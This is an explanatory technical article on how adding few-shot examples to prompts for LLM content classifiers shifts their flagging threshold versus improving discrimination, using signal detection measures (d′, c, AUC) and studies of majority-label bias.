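# Sensitivity and false positives when few-shot examples are used to prompt LLM content classifiers

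## How a prompted content classifier works and the two errors it makes

A content classifier sorts content, such as forum posts, product reviews or a chatbot's answers, into items that break a rule and items that do not. Platforms use classifiers to decide what to remove or send to a human reviewer, and AI companies use them to catch harmful requests to their models and harmful outputs from them. Traditionally, people label thousands of items, and a model learns from the labels to identify violations. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the policy from what the violating items have in common, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

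To classify content with a large language model, the builder writes a prompt that contains the policy and the item to be judged, and asks for a label. OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models for this use, and suggested that a gaming forum might use them to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find reviews that seem fake. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform these models, but rewriting a prompt is far quicker than collecting labels.

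The builder can also put a few examples of correctly labeled content between the policy and the item to be classified. Prompting with examples is called few-shot, and prompting without them is called zero-shot. Adding examples often makes a classifier catch more violating content but also flag more innocent content.

### From a prompt to a score

Here is a complete few-shot prompt for the gaming forum:

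```
Policy: A post is violating if it offers or asks for a way
to cheat in the game. Any other post is benign.

Post: Selling an aimbot the anti-cheat can't see. Message me.
Label: violating

Post: Patch notes are up, and the fishing quest works again.
Label: benign

Post: Anyone know a trick for getting past the second boss?
Label:
```

The model continues the text with one word, "violating" or "benign". Other builders ask for different formats. In an example from UC San Diego's documentation, the policy prohibits requests for passwords and secret keys, and the model returns a small data record containing a 1 or a 0.

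Prompts used in practice have much the same layout. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's as an instruction, a policy and the content, joined end to end. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a YouTube title followed by "Classification:", and its examples are 8 to 14 earlier titles with the answer filled in. For open-weight models, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses ten examples for each unsafe label and ten safe ones for contrast, so a prompt covering its four sexual-content labels contains fifty examples before the post to be classified.

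A language model calculates probabilities before it returns a word. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. After the final "Label:", most of the probability should fall on the two label words. Suppose that for the question about the boss the model gives "violating" 0.30 and "benign" 0.60, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over line breaks and odd spellings. A program that takes only the most likely word receives "benign" without the probabilities, which show that "benign" was only twice as likely as "violating".

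The score keeps that information:

score = log p(violating) − log p(benign)

For the boss question, the score is log 0.30 − log 0.60, or −0.69 in natural logarithms. A positive score means "violating" is the more likely label. Because the softmax divides by the same total for both labels, the score also equals the difference between their logits, and the remaining 0.10 of probability does not affect it.

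Many authors report a probability instead. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, apply the softmax to the two label tokens alone. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), which describes a labelling system at LinkedIn, does the same with YES and NO. The result equals 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is one third in this example. The probability ranks items in the same order as the score, so a cut-off on one scale can be converted to the other. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, and 0.9 to a score of about 2.2.

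The score is sometimes hard to obtain. The readout needs label words that are single tokens, which favours short answers like YES and NO (a tokenizer may well split "violating" in two). Some set-ups look only at the most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, searches the top 20 tokens for the opposite label and, if that label is missing, gives the chosen one a probability of 1. All such items then get the same extreme score, so no cut-off can separate them.

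If an API returns no token probabilities, the builder can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tried this on 25 model-dataset pairs in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. The stated numbers ranked items surprisingly well but gave only 1 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a cut-off. Each number refers to the label the model chose, so the builder has to convert 95% confidence in "benign" to 5% for "violating" before comparing it with other items.

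When a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the label appears, and Liu and colleagues found that the label probabilities then cluster near 0 and 1. On one of their tasks, with the cut-off set strictly enough that 90% of flags were correct, the classifier caught 5% of the violating items. When the model gave a first decision, answered some sub-questions and then gave a final decision, the scores spread out and the share caught rose to 59%.

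### The default threshold

A classifier flags an item when its score is above a threshold. A builder who takes whichever word the model returns has also set a threshold, perhaps without noticing. That threshold is zero, because "violating" is the more likely word exactly when log p(violating) exceeds log p(benign), which makes the score positive. The value zero comes from how the program reads the answer, not from the policy or a view about which mistakes are worse.

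A threshold of zero is right if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the two errors are equally harmful. Let p be the probability that an item violates the policy. If p is accurate, flagging is worthwhile when p × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm). This is the same as log(p / (1 − p)) being greater than log(harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss), so the second logarithm is the threshold. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be −2.2, and the harmless question about the boss gets flagged.

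The other condition, accurate probabilities, can't safely be assumed either. Weng and colleagues gave the same inputs to seven models that handle images and text, using 15 differently worded prompts for the same task. The probability of "unsafe" for a given input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings. For the middling prompt in each comparison, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. A score of zero therefore doesn't have the same meaning across prompts, and adding examples changes a prompt more than rewording a sentence does.

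Engineers can move the threshold without changing the model. In LinkedIn's earlier system, the model wrote out a list of answers, which gave engineers yes-or-no decisions and no threshold to adjust. *From Generation to Scoring* explains that with a score for each item, they can use labelled data to choose the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Microsoft's catalogue page for Meta's safety classifier, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes a similar arrangement, in which the probability of the first token serves as the "unsafe" score.

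### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose the forum runs its classifier, without examples and at the default threshold, on 10,000 posts of which 500 are violating. Every post ends up in one of four cells (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Benign | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 730 | 9,270 | 10,000 |

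The two kinds of error are the 150 misses and the 380 false positives. A miss leaves a violating post in place, harming its readers or its target. A false positive burdens an author who did nothing wrong and the reviewer who has to sort it out. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary on the British communications regulator's plans for automated moderation, argues that a few false positives are enough to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression.

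All the usual measures come from this table:

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence (π) | violating items / all items | 5% |
| Recall (R) | flagged violating items / all violating items | 70% |
| False-positive rate (F) | flagged benign items / all benign items | 4% |
| Flagging rate | flagged items / all items | 7.3% |
| Precision | flagged violating items / all flagged items | 48% |
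| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.57 |

Recall and the false-positive rate together make up the classifier's operating point, and lowering the threshold never lowers either. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the false-positive rate is 4%, but 52% of flags are wrong because benign posts outnumber violating ones by nineteen to one. Accuracy is even less useful, because the classifier gets 94.7% of posts right and a program that flagged nothing would get 95%.

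Precision depends on the classifier and also on the traffic. Of all items, a share πR is violating and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is benign and flagged. The flagging rate is the sum of the two, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With the forum's numbers, precision is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.038), or 48%. If R and F stay the same but prevalence rises to one half, precision rises to 95%. Bonagiri and colleagues used a test set of videos that was half harmful and half harmless, as many benchmarks are. Precision measured on such a set does not carry over to a forum where one post in twenty breaks the rules. Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1.

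F1 also ignores the benign items that a classifier correctly leaves alone, which matters a good deal for claims about few-shot examples. When violating items are common, a classifier can flag nearly everything and still get a good F1 score. Bonagiri and colleagues ran two commercial tools on their videos as baselines. Perspective, Google's scorer for toxic comments, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 50.2%, while OpenAI's moderation service had 86.7% and 53.7%. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 66.4% and 66.3%, and flagging every video would have scored 66.7%. Yet their recall and precision imply quite different false-positive rates, of about 97% for Perspective and 75% for OpenAI's service.

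### When a classifier flags more

When nobody sets the threshold, different models balance precision and recall very differently. *CoPE* (2025) introduces a small model for labelling content against a written policy and compares it with two general ones. Across its categories of content, GPT-4o had a precision of 91–100% and a recall of 17–93%, whereas Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 87–96% and a precision of only 33–62%. Llama may be the worse classifier, but part of the gap could come from where each model's default threshold falls. Precision and recall measured at a single threshold are not enough to separate the two explanations.

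When a builder adds examples to a prompt, it can be similarly unclear whether the classifier has become better at telling violating posts from benign ones or only more likely to flag posts. Suppose the forum adds its two labelled posts to the prompt and runs the 10,000 again. The classifier now catches 425 of the 500 violating posts, up from 350, and flags 950 benign ones, up from 380. Recall has risen from 70% to 85% and the false-positive rate from 4% to 10%, while precision has fallen from 48% to 31%.

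One way to test whether the examples helped the model tell violating posts from benign ones, or only shifted its threshold, is to remove them and lower the threshold until the zero-shot classifier also catches 425 violating posts. If it then flags about 950 benign posts, the examples did no more than a threshold change would have done. If it flags 1,500, the examples helped the model tell the two kinds of post apart, and if it flags 600, they made it worse at doing so. Signal detection theory measures the two effects separately, using d′ for how far apart the scores of violating and benign items lie and c for where the threshold sits.

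Adding examples has had opposite effects in tests of real classifiers. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that take a written prompt but return a probability directly. They compared each model's results with no examples and with the five labelled posts most similar to the one being classified, keeping the cut-off at 0.5. They reported F1 and AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen offensive post scores higher than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off.

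Adding examples to the prompt raised Jev's F1 on a collection of tweets from 62.3% to 64.6% and its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.816. On a different set of social-media posts, examples raised Laya's F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%, but Laya also flagged far more posts. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

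## Telling a moved threshold from better discrimination

Signal detection theory, a framework for analysing decisions based on imperfect evidence, separates how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two people who take a memory test. Each sees 25 faces they have studied and 25 new ones. Participant A says "old" to 84% of the studied faces and 16% of the new ones, and Participant B to 98% and 50%. According to the theory, their memories are about equally good and B just says "old" more readily, even though A gets 84% of the answers right and B only 74%.

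Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) recount in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that radiologists in the 1940s often disagreed about the same X-ray, partly because some needed less evidence than others before they reported disease. Better eyesight or training would not have fixed disagreements that arose for this reason. Similarly, when a classifier flags more content after a builder adds examples to its prompt, the builder has to distinguish a lower threshold for flagging from a better ability to tell violating content from benign content.

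### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the gaming forum collects its classifier's scores for several hundred violating posts and several hundred benign ones, and draws a histogram for each group. Violating posts score higher on average, but the histograms overlap. A veiled offer of a cheat might score −1, and a harmless joke about cheating might score +1. Recall is the share of violating posts that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign posts that do. Psychologists call these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

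Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together, so the forum can catch more violating posts and flag fewer benign ones only by reducing the overlap between the two groups' scores. The overlap shrinks when the groups' average scores move apart or when the scores within each group cluster more tightly around their average.

Researchers who study people cannot see these histograms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes an airport screener as comparing a subjective feeling of evidence with a criterion, and researchers have to infer both from the screener's answers. The builder of an LLM classifier can often record the score itself, and so can check assumptions that psychologists have to accept without checking.

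A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags no posts, and ends in the top right, where it flags all of them. If the scores carry no information, the curve is a straight diagonal. The better the discrimination, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner. Moving the threshold moves the operating point along the same curve, while better discrimination puts it on a higher one. To find out what the examples did, the builder can check whether the few-shot operating point lies on the zero-shot curve.

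### From two rates to d′ and c

When only one operating point is known, the rest of the curve has to come from an assumption about the shape of the two histograms. In the theory's simplest version, both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, σ. The average scores of violating and benign items are μv and μb, and the threshold is t.

The calculation uses a function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. That curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets provide the function as NORM.S.INV. Under the assumption of equal bell curves,

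z(R) = (μv − t) / σ and z(F) = (μb − t) / σ

Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold and leaves the distance between the averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(R) − z(F) = (μv − μb) / σ

Averaging the two and changing the sign gives the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the averages:

c = −½[z(R) + z(F)] = (t − midpoint) / σ

A d′ of 0 means the classifier cannot tell the groups apart. When c is 0, the threshold sits at the midpoint, and the classifier misses violating items at the same rate as it flags benign ones. A positive c means it leans toward not flagging, and a negative c means it leans toward flagging. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the two groups average 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. Many writers on signal detection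 call d′ "sensitivity", a word that medicine and machine learning use for recall.

Because c measures the threshold relative to the two distributions, it can change while the threshold itself stays at zero. If examples raise every score by 1, the midpoint also rises by 1, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1. In a program that simply picks the likelier label, a "moved threshold" is a shift in the scores like this one.

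### A worked comparison

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 without examples, and a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 with them. A better set of examples, shown in the last row of the table, reaches a recall of 0.95 at the same false-positive rate (all figures are invented).

| | R | F | z(R) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
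| Zero-shot | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.84 | −2.33 | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.28 | −1.88 | 3.16 | 0.30 |
| Few-shot, better examples | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.64 | −1.88 | 3.53 | 0.12 |

Between the first two rows, the examples had the same effect as lowering the threshold. Recall rises by ten percentage points and the false-positive rate by only two, so balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign items not flagged, rises from 89.5% to 93.5%. But d′ does not change, because recall and the false-positive rate moved by almost the same amount on the z scale, 0.44 and 0.45. Their percentage-point changes differ because a given shift in the threshold changes a rate near 1% by far fewer points than a rate near 80%. Only c changed, from 0.74 to 0.30.

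In the same comparison, if the standard deviation of the scores is 2 log-odds units, the examples raised the average violating score from about 1.7 to 2.6 and the average benign score from about −4.7 to −3.8, an increase of 0.9 in both. The builder could have reached the same operating point without the examples by setting the threshold at −0.9.

d′ also rises by 0.36 with the better examples. If the builder had lowered the zero-shot threshold until the classifier flagged 3% of benign items, recall would have been 90%. So ten of the fifteen points gained in recall came from flagging more readily, and five came from better discrimination.

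On the forum in the previous section, few-shot examples raised recall from 70% to 85% and the false-positive rate from 4% to 10%. d′ rose from 2.28 to 2.32, while c fell from 0.61 to 0.12. According to the formulas, the zero-shot classifier would have flagged about 1,020 benign posts at 85% recall, compared with the few-shot classifier's 950. Discrimination therefore improved slightly at most, and 500 violating posts are too few to establish that it did.

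Any such comparison needs a rule for how much change in d′ to ignore. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that judges from images whether damaged buildings are unsafe, counts a change as a pure shift in the criterion if d′ changes by at most 0.10 and c by more than 0.10. The few-shot classifier in the table's second row and the forum's classifier both meet that test, but the classifier with better examples does not.

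A fixed tolerance doesn't adjust for the size of the test set. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, instead resamples the test runs to get a range of plausible values. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, d′ went from 1.27 to 1.32. The value of c, which is higher when a model is more reluctant to abstain, went from 0.49 to 0.76, and the 95% interval for that rise was 0.14 to 0.41. The newer model was more inclined to act but hardly better at distinguishing when it shouldn't.

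The rates alone are sometimes enough to tell a moved threshold from better discrimination. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did equally well on tasks where acting was right, but Pro did 20.7 percentage points better on tasks where abstaining was right. If Pro had differed only in its threshold, it would have done worse than Flash on the first kind of task, so the gap has to come from better discrimination.

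### What moves d′ and c in language models

Researchers have measured d′ and c in language models under several kinds of change, but rarely when examples are added. Changing the instructions is the most similar, since it also alters the prompt but not the item itself. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote 72 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a user's request) and recorded what 13 models refused under each. The prompts set eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, at three levels of detail. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

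Prompts that put refusal first gave an average c of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and c was lower with refusal first in all 13 models. After controlling for model and level of detail, the choice of priority explained 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of the remaining variation in d′. More detailed instructions also made the models more likely to refuse. From the vaguest to the most detailed prompts, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose only slightly, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with exactly those values would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%.

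These effect sizes are rough. A language model decided which responses counted as refusals, and a human rater agreed with 69% of the 105 labels they checked, which covered six kinds of response. Three of the 13 models also saw only about 30 requests each, but c still moved more than d′ in the ten models that saw all 850. It is reasonable to expect examples to have a similar effect, although a labelled post might show the model where the line falls between a cheat and a gameplay tip, which an instruction to be careful does not.

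In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested the theory's central assumption more directly by varying the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt, which should affect only readiness. Six open-weight models, each tested before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average. It also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and in 28 of 72 comparisons the change was larger than sampling error would readily explain.

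In a third of the comparisons, c did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Among the 14 comparisons without that problem, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three, so the assumption holds approximately. The average change in d′ of 0.14 would still exceed the tolerance of 0.10 in *FearCaut-Qwen*, and a change of that size after adding examples may not mean the model has learned from them.

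If a judge believes that 80% of texts are from an AI instead of 20%, its log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8), or 2.77, for every text. An equal rise is a pure threshold move because it keeps the texts in the same order and leaves d′ unchanged. In Laubrock's data, the models' scores before assistant training rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, but by nearly the same amount for each text. After it, the scores of five of the six models rose by 3.67 to 10.93, and the rise varied considerably between texts. Uneven rises can reorder texts, although d′ changed by similar amounts before and after assistant training.

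Laubrock also tried labelled examples, which did improve discrimination. With 16 examples before each text, half human and half AI, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. The gain on chat messages ranged from 0.01 for the assistant version of OLMo 2 7B to 0.83 for the base version of Qwen3 8B. Two examples hardly helped. Laubrock calculated d′ from the ranking of all the scores, without using a threshold, so a moved threshold cannot explain the gains.

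However, these results come from an unusual task. Without examples, many of the models were at or below chance, and scored human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. The examples showed them which features go with which label, but the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B still ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A model that already has a fair idea of what cheating in a game looks like has less to correct, so examples may well improve it less.

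Training on labelled examples can also change both discrimination and the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to compute each correct answer and how strongly the facts supported it, so they could place every model's threshold on one scale. When they trained four of the models on correctly labelled questions, discrimination improved, the threshold moved close to where the rule put it, and accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 percentage points.

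In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues trained the same four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations had been pushed toward answering "Yes". This moved the threshold without significantly changing discrimination. On outside benchmarks, two of the models gained up to six points of balanced accuracy where they had acted too rarely, while models that had acted too often mostly lost accuracy or stayed level. If a zero-shot classifier flags too rarely, adding examples could likewise raise its accuracy by moving the threshold, without improving discrimination.

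When the researchers instead steered models with settings chosen from fifty labelled items, adding a constant to the score of the answer word worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases. For a content classifier, adding a constant to the score of "violating" is the same as lowering the threshold.

Their results also limit how a builder can use c, because it depends on which items are in the test set. If the benign posts are mostly jokes about cheating, they score higher on average than ordinary posts. This raises the midpoint and lowers c, even with the same model and threshold. The builder should therefore compare c with and without examples on the same items, not across benchmarks. The ratio of violating to benign items doesn't affect c, because each rate uses only one of the two groups.

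A value of c can also reflect a bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "No" meant using the tool, and found that in 4 of 16 models the bias against using the tool was mainly a bias toward answering "No". A moderation prompt that asks for "violating" or "benign" could have the same problem.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, only moves the threshold. Three models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers in all. Cacioli scored each answer by the average log-probability of its words and measured how well the scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Higher temperatures shifted the criterion but also improved this separation, even though the models got fewer answers right. The models wrote different answers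 at each temperature, so the items being scored had changed.

That problem does not arise when a classifier scores each post by the log-odds of two labels. Temperature then divides every score by the same number, which changes neither the order of the posts nor which of them score above zero. If the program instead samples the label from the probabilities, a higher temperature adds noise to the decisions.

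Cacioli also tested instructions to answer liberally or conservatively, which are more relevant to prompts, and found that they did not cleanly shift the criterion. The conservative instruction moved the criterion, c, by at most 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth's instructions controlled readiness much better, but they concerned refusals, and most of the models were larger than Cacioli's, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A builder therefore can't assume that text in a prompt will shift the threshold without also changing discrimination.

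### When d′ is misleading

The formulas for d′ and c assume that violating and benign scores are equally spread out. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if they aren't, d′ changes with the threshold even when the distributions stay the same, and that yes-or-no answers alone cannot reveal the problem. Unequal spread is common in experiments on people. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, the evidence often varies more when there is something to detect than when there isn't.

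A builder whose classifier outputs scores can check whether the distributions are normal and equally spread by plotting z(R) against z(F) at many thresholds. Normal distributions give a straight line, and equal spreads give it a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.54 and 0.84 at the standard temperature, which means the scores of correct answers varied more than those of incorrect ones. The scores of violating posts might likewise vary more than those of non-violating posts, since some violations are blatant and others veiled, but builders have to measure this for each classifier.

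Unequal spreads can change the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the zero-shot classifier again starts at a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. If the builder lowers the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.03, recall rises only to 0.87, and d′ falls from 3.17 to 2.99 although the model is the same. The few-shot classifier had a recall of 0.90 at that false-positive rate, so its examples did improve discrimination, even though d′ was unchanged from the zero-shot classifier's starting point.

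A measure called dₐ allows for this. If r is the standard deviation of the violating scores divided by that of the benign scores, which is 1 divided by the slope, then

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + r²)) × [r × z(R) − z(F)]

(Cacioli prints the same formula but defines the ratio upside down, which is inconsistent with the formula.) In the example, dₐ stays at 2.71 when the builder lowers the zero-shot threshold, and is 2.92 with the few-shot examples. But a single operating point is not enough to determine r. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one point for each model and prompt, so their curves show what the equal-spread formula implies, not how the models would behave at other thresholds.

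Low false-positive rates can also make the result depend on a few items. With 100 benign items in the test set, a rate of 0.01 is one flagged item. Flagging a second would lower the zero-shot d′ from 3.17 to 2.90.

If the classifier flags no benign items, z(0) is minus infinity and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total in each group. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 violating items and flags none of 100 benign ones, the corrected d′ is 3.41. If it flags none of 1,000 benign items instead, the corrected d′ is 4.12. The larger figure partly reflects stronger evidence that false positives are rare, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of discrimination. The builder should test both versions of the prompt on the same items, apply the correction to both, and treat values this high with caution.

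### The area under the curve

When scores are available, the builder can draw the ROC curve from the data and measure the area under it. This is the AUROC of the previous section, which many authors shorten to AUC. Unlike d′, it makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. If they are equal bell curves, the area and d′ carry the same information:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z, and converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. The zero-shot classifier in the worked example, with a d′ of 3.17, has an AUC of 0.987. Laubrock used the formula in reverse to convert each measured AUC into a d′. This works even when a model gives every item the same label, as long as its scores differ. The size of the test set still limits how high a d′ the method can return. With 100 items in each group the maximum is 3.64, so the method could register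 only a small improvement on the classifier in the worked example.

The AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates, including rates of 30% or 60% at which no forum would run a classifier. The zero-shot classifier with a slope of 0.6 has an AUC of 0.972 and catches 80% of violating posts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A classifier with equal spreads and the same AUC would catch only 65% at that rate. Examples could therefore raise the AUC and still lower recall at the low false-positive rates a forum would accept. A forum that can tolerate false positives on only 1% of benign posts should compare the recall of the two prompts at that rate.

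## Why examples move the threshold

Adding examples can change which posts a classifier flags even though the policy and the threshold stay the same. To see how, it helps to split the score into two parts:

score(x, D) = e(x) + b(D)

Here x is the post, D is the set of examples, and e(x) is the evidence from the post itself. The term b(D) is an offset that the examples add to every post's score, and it is zero when the prompt contains no examples. The program still flags posts that score above zero, which now means posts whose evidence exceeds −b(D). As in the previous section, raising every score equally works like lowering the threshold, so d′ stays the same and c falls by b(D)/σ.

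This is a simplification, because good examples can also sharpen e(x), and the offset can vary from post to post, especially when the builder picks new examples for each one. But a single offset explains much of what researchers have observed.

### The mix of labels

Suppose a model treats the examples as a random sample of the forum's posts. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a post is violating are the sum of two terms. One measures how much more typical the text is of violating posts than of benign ones, and the other is the log-odds of the base rate. The model would estimate the base rate from the labels, so

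b(D) = ln(number of violating examples / number of benign examples)

Four violating and four benign examples give an offset of ln 1, or 0. Six violating and two benign examples give ln 3, or about 1.1. The second set would raise the score of a harmless joke about cheating from −0.8 to 0.3, and the program would flag it.

The table applies the formula to the classifier from the previous section's worked comparison, with a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. It assumes that a balanced set of examples leaves both rates unchanged.

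| Violating examples out of 8 | Offset | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1.95 | 45% | 0.05% |
| 2 | −1.10 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 80% | 1.0% |
| 6 | +1.10 | 92% | 3.8% |
| 7 | +1.95 | 97% | 8.8% |

All five rows have the same d′, so the model separates violating from benign content equally well in each. A builder who compared only recall might wrongly conclude that seven violating examples had greatly improved this ability.

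However, a balanced set of examples may not be neutral. If the model's prior probability that a post breaks the rules is about 5%, its prior log-odds are −2.9. Four examples of each kind would move that prior to 50%, raising every score by 2.9. This may be one reason even balanced examples often make a classifier flag more posts.

Real models follow the formula only loosely, as they did when Laubrock stated the base rate in the prompt. So the figure of 1.1 is a useful reference point for the effect of six violating examples out of eight, but it should not be read as a prediction.

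The idea that examples shift a model's answers in this way goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), a study of GPT-3. In one test, a version with 2.7 billion parameters saw four examples, then labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Half the test sentences were positive, but when most of the examples were positive, the model answered "positive" far too often. Researchers now call this majority-label bias. With a single example, the models often repeated its label. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one.

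Zhao and colleagues concluded that such biases typically cause a simple shift in the model's probabilities. For one film-review prompt that produced many false positives, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. In log-odds, that is an offset of about 0.75.

The same bias appeared in much larger commercial models. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify malignant skin lesions in photographs. It also asked GPT-4o and Gemini to identify collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but left Claude out of this task because it declined to answer too often. With the number of examples held constant, the share of test images that the models classified as positive rose almost in a straight line with the share of positive examples, except at two points on the X-ray task where every example was positive.

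The models also picked up separate base rates for different groups of patients. When malignant examples were more common for one range of skin tones, the rate of malignant predictions differed between the groups by up to about 30 percentage points. On the X-rays, a similar imbalance between men and women produced a difference of only about 10 points, perhaps because the models were worse at recognising a patient's sex. So the offset varied between items. If most of the violating examples in a moderation prompt used one dialect, they might similarly cause more false positives for its speakers.

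The effect is sometimes asymmetrical. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers and returned "Yes" to accept or "No" to reject. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. The table shows results for 200 answers from one of their two datasets. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of them. The last two columns are calculated from the error counts.

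| "Yes" examples out of 4 | Judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | d′ | c |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.84 | −1.12 |

Three "Yes" examples moved the threshold, c, by about 1, while sensitivity, d′, stayed within the range of the other sets. A single "Yes" example among four should have had the opposite effect, but it hardly changed the acceptance rate. The second dataset showed the same pattern. Its acceptance rate was 83% after three "Yes" examples and within 2.5 points of the human rate of 63.5% for the other sets.

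Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to answer "Yes", so "No" examples first had to cancel that tendency. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on average. Alternatively, many answers may have scored just below zero and few just above, so equal offsets in the two directions would flip very different numbers of answers. The researchers did not record the scores, so they could not check either explanation. The evidence also comes from only one set with three "Yes" examples, which had a different mix of question types and may also have differed in its final label.

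When every example has the same label, one of the counts is zero and the formula for the offset breaks down. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this case on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. In the main task, the models read short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answered "dog" or "cat". After eight examples all labeled "cat", they got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51–86% after balanced examples. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, had 42% accuracy with seven "cat" labels out of eight and 0% with eight.

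Liu argues that the models treated the labels in the prompt as the complete list of possible answers, rather than estimating a base rate. When the examples had a variety of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", which carry no information about how common dogs are, four models still gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42–67% on the nonsense words.

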